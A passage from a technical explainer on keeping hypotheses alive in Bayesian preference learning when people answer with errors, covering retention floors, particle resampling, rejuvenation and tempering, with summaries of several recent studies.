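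At an assumed error rate of 10%, each yes multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.5 by nine. The odds in favour of 0.5 fall from 92 to about 10, then 1.1, then 0.13, so w = 0.6 overtakes it on the third answer. Under fixed share, w = 0.6 narrowly overtakes it on the second, because fixed share also returns weight between answers. After three answers, the true weight of 0.6 is still tied with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at 24% each, because all four predicted the same answers. One correct no at t = 0.65 raises w = 0.6 to about 60%.

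In general, if the leading hypothesis has weight W, the floor is f and the assumed accuracy is p, the number of contrary answers needed is the smallest whole number greater than

ln(W/f) ÷ ln(p/(1 − p))

Without a floor, the number of contrary answers needed to reverse the odds depends on how long the bias lasted. Twenty biased answers at t = 0.55 make the odds 9²⁰ to one, or about 12 billion billion to one, and reversing them takes 21 contrary answers. The table compares this result with the results for four floors.

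| Floor for each weight | Answers needed, 10% error rate | Answers needed, 20% error rate | Total weight reserved for the eight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 7 | 10 | 0.0008% |
| One in a hundred million | 9 | 14 | 0.000008% |
| None, after 20 biased answers | 21 | 21 | 0 |

Even a tiny floor more than halves the recovery time at a 10% error rate, because the number of answers needed for recovery grows only with the logarithm of 1/f. Floors are therefore also practical for long lists. If a designer has a million hypotheses and reserves 8% of the weight for the rivals, each rival's floor is only 0.000008%, but recovery still takes eight answers.

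Under the 1% floor, at least 8% of the weight always stays on wrong hypotheses, even if the renter never makes another mistake, so a program that stops asking questions when one hypothesis reaches 95% would never stop.

A high floor also makes the program retain less of the earlier evidence. If w = 0.6 has reached 92%, three wrong answers in a row at t = 0.55 will let w = 0.5 overtake it. A person who answers wrongly 10% of the time has about an 8% chance of giving three wrong answers in a row somewhere in 100 answers. With a floor of one in a hundred million, it would take nine wrong answers in a row for w = 0.5 to overtake w = 0.6.

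A program with the correct error rate would rarely need a floor to protect against random slips. Suppose it starts with equal weights and repeats the question at t = 0.55, and the renter slips 10% of the time. Wrong answers will outnumber right ones by three at some point in only about one session in 729, however long the sessions last. So a designer who adds a floor is mainly protecting against systematic errors.

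The floor helps only if the bias ends. If every advert continues to quote weekly rents, the renter never gives a contrary answer and w = 0.6 stays at 1%. The floor can also help a false hypothesis recover. If the website had started with monthly rents and then switched to weekly ones, w = 0.5 would have overtaken w = 0.6 just as quickly, in three answers. A retention floor makes the program follow recent choices, so it protects the true preference only if those choices are more trustworthy than the earlier ones.

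### How a particle disappears

A program can give every hypothesis a minimum weight only if it can list them all. When the hypotheses are continuous reward weights or sentences, the program often keeps a finite set of hypotheses, called particles, and a particle can disappear even though no test has rejected it.

As answers accumulate, a few particles come to have nearly all the weight, and the program spends most of its time updating the rest. It monitors this with the *effective sample size*:

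ESS = 1 ÷ (the sum of the squared weights)

Nine equal weights give an effective sample size (ESS) of 9. After the renter's original six answers, with the slip at t = 0.55 and an assumed error rate of 10%, the hypothesis w = 0.5 has a weight of 0.80 and the ESS is 1.5. Many programs *resample* when the ESS falls below half the number of particles. They draw a new population at random from the old one, in proportion to the weights, and then make all the new weights equal.

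The true weight, w = 0.6, still has a probability of 9%. But if the program draws nine new particles independently, it misses w = 0.6 in 43% of cases, so resampling can eliminate by chance a hypothesis that the likelihood floor had preserved. In general, a hypothesis with weight v disappears from K independent draws with probability (1 − v)^K, so a program needs about 300 particles to keep a hypothesis with a weight of 1% in 95% of cases.

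*Rejuvenation* makes up for such losses by proposing a change to each particle after resampling. In the usual version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the program accepts a change with probability

the posterior of the new hypothesis ÷ the posterior of the old one

or always, if this ratio is above 1. (The formula assumes that the reverse change is equally likely to be proposed.) A particle at w = 0.5 might get the proposal 0.6. After the six answers, the program would accept it one time in nine. After one more correct answer at t = 0.55, the two weights would have the same number of mismatches and it would always accept.

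Rejuvenation can restore hypotheses that resampling dropped by chance, but it doesn't correct for biased answers, because the acceptance ratio uses the whole record. After twenty biased answers, the chance of accepting a move from 0.5 to 0.6 is one in 9²⁰. The renter would have to give about twenty contrary answers before w = 0.6 could become the most probable hypothesis. A retention floor reduces that number because, unlike rejuvenation, it discounts old evidence.

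A third technique, *tempering*, flattens the weights early on so that fewer particles disappear before the program has seen much evidence. One way is to divide the logarithm of each likelihood by a temperature that starts high and falls to 1. At an assumed error rate of 5%, the odds against a hypothesis with four more mismatches than another are about 130,000 to one. A temperature of 10 reduces them to 3.2 to one. Since the temperature ends at 1, the full odds eventually apply.

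### Particle methods in recent studies

Researchers have combined these techniques in several recent systems, but few of them learn what people want.

In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), a simulated robot learned rewards from people's preferences about where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. People taught it by building pairs of arrangements, one better and one worse. After each pair, the robot updated 2,000 particles, each a set of nine reward weights. It gave less weight to particles that disagreed with the person but kept them in the population. The paper's mathematical analysis instead assumes that such particles are removed, so its exact results don't apply to the robot.

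The 101 participants and a simulated second teacher took turns teaching the robot, and participants could not see the other teacher's lessons. In some rounds, the robot first showed a pair of arrangements to convey something it had already learned. When it chose the pair that would best correct the participant's beliefs about what it knew, its final estimate of the reward was slightly closer to the true reward than when it showed nothing (an effect size of 0.30).

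Such displays could also help when a correct hypothesis is eliminated, because a person who sees the robot's mistaken belief can supply the contrary evidence needed to restore the hypothesis. The study did not test this. Participants worked from a picture of the correct arrangement, so the experiment cannot show how people's errors about their own tastes would affect the particles.

Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, use "preference" differently, to mean an expert's judgement about what causes what. Each particle is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. When asked about two variables, the expert says which one directly affects the other or that there is no direct link. The expert may be wrong, so an answer changes the weights without setting any to zero. After resampling, the program proposes small edits to the graphs, such as adding,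 removing or reversing an arrow.

In tests on artificial graphs, protein signalling data and a gene perturbation benchmark, choosing questions by information gain found the true graph faster than choosing them at random. The method also stayed competitive when the expert departed from the assumed model in several realistic ways. It could be useful for eliciting preferences from people who make mistakes, but we can't learn from it how they make those mistakes.

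Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, studied how children discover a rule. They modelled 100 children aged seven to ten who had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A key could open a box only if its number matched the number of shapes on the box, and even then it sometimes failed. An experimenter had told the children to match colours, which worked only for the red box. Two thirds of the children opened every box, but only 15% then applied the true rule to new boxes.

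The researchers' model allows for keys that fail when they should work, but not for keys that work when they should fail. A rule loses some weight if it predicts that a key will work and the key fails. If it predicts that a key will fail and the key works, the likelihood is zero and the rule is eliminated. This is sensible for locks, which don't open by accident. But a person choosing between two flats can misclick on either one, so a reward hypothesis needs to give both choices a nonzero probability.

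The model that fitted the children best combined this allowance for unreliable keys with a generator that kept proposing new rules. Removing the generator made the fit much worse (an effect size of 1.34), while removing the allowance had a smaller effect (0.39). With both components, the model ended on the true rule in about 20% of simulations. Without the generator, it always did, because no other available rule fitted the evidence.

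In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026), each particle is a hypothesis in ordinary language. A language model applies the hypothesis to labelled examples, and another call revises it. An earlier method kept a single hypothesis and accepted every revision, so one bad revision could permanently overwrite a good hypothesis. On one task, the earlier method's accuracy ranged from 32% to 100% between runs on the same data.

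Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first accepts a revision with a probability that depends on how well it fits the latest examples. The second weights the particles by their fit, with a temperature that falls from 10 to 1, and resamples them. Both assume a 5% error rate in classification tasks, so a single wrong label cannot eliminate a hypothesis.

In one task, the system had to discover that a number's label depends on whether the sum of its digits is even. The weighted particles reached 100% accuracy in every run. Five separate runs of the earlier method, combined by an equal-weight vote, averaged 67.2% because the wrong hypotheses outvoted the right ones. This is good evidence for weighting hypotheses by how well they fit, but weaker evidence about human error, since the labels in this task followed the rule exactly.

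The weighted version calculates fit from only the last 40 examples. If a person gave 100 biased answers at t = 0.55 followed by good ones, w = 0.6 would lead after 21 good answers instead of 101. A rolling window therefore works rather like a retention floor, and also helps only if the recent answers are better than the earlier ones.

### Hypotheses that were missing from the start

A retention floor cannot protect a hypothesis that isn't on the list. The bound for fixed share, for example, compares the program only with the experts it has. If the renter also cares about street noise, the program may come to predict as well as the best of the nine weights even though none of them describes the renter.

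Rejuvenation can add new hypotheses only if its moves can reach them. Bonilla and colleagues' program can in principle turn any causal graph into any other, one arrow at a time, although it may get stuck if the intermediate graphs fit the data badly. A move that shifts w by 0.1 can reach every weight on rent, but it cannot add street noise as a feature. That would require a move that introduces new features, and the designer would have to supply a source of them.

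A language model is one such source, but it may never propose the true hypothesis. When Qin and colleagues used language models to write rules as short programs, DeepSeek V3.2 never discovered the true rule, even with ten particles, a full description of the boxes, and keys that always worked. GPT-5.2 succeeded with a single particle. If a model has a 1% chance of writing the right hypothesis at each attempt, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing it. If the chance is practically zero, resampling and rejuvenation don't help, however many particles there are.

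One safeguard is to have the language model generate only some of the proposals. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this, using 20 particles to learn the rules of video games. A language model suggests rules based on a previous player's advice, and the program averages the probabilities of these suggestions with a second set that doesn't depend on the advice. A rule that the language model doesn't suggest therefore keeps half its usual chance of being proposed. This works because the researchers wrote out the possible types of rule in advance, which nobody can do for every taste a person might have.

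Littlestone and Warmuth offer a stronger guarantee for any infinite list that a computer can generate in order. Their program starts with a few experts and adds more from the list after each wrong prediction. Each new expert gets a preset weight with no penalty for earlier mismatches, whereas BED-LLM tests each new proposal against the whole conversation. The number of wrong predictions grows only with the best expert's mismatches plus the logarithm of its position on the list.

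However, the number of active experts can grow quickly. With r = 1/2 and starting weights that fall roughly as the inverse square of an expert's position in the list, the program has about 1,560 active experts after ten wrong predictions and 97,000 after twenty. If a computer listed every paragraph about a viewer's tastes in order of length, an accurate one would be too far down the list for the program ever to reach it.
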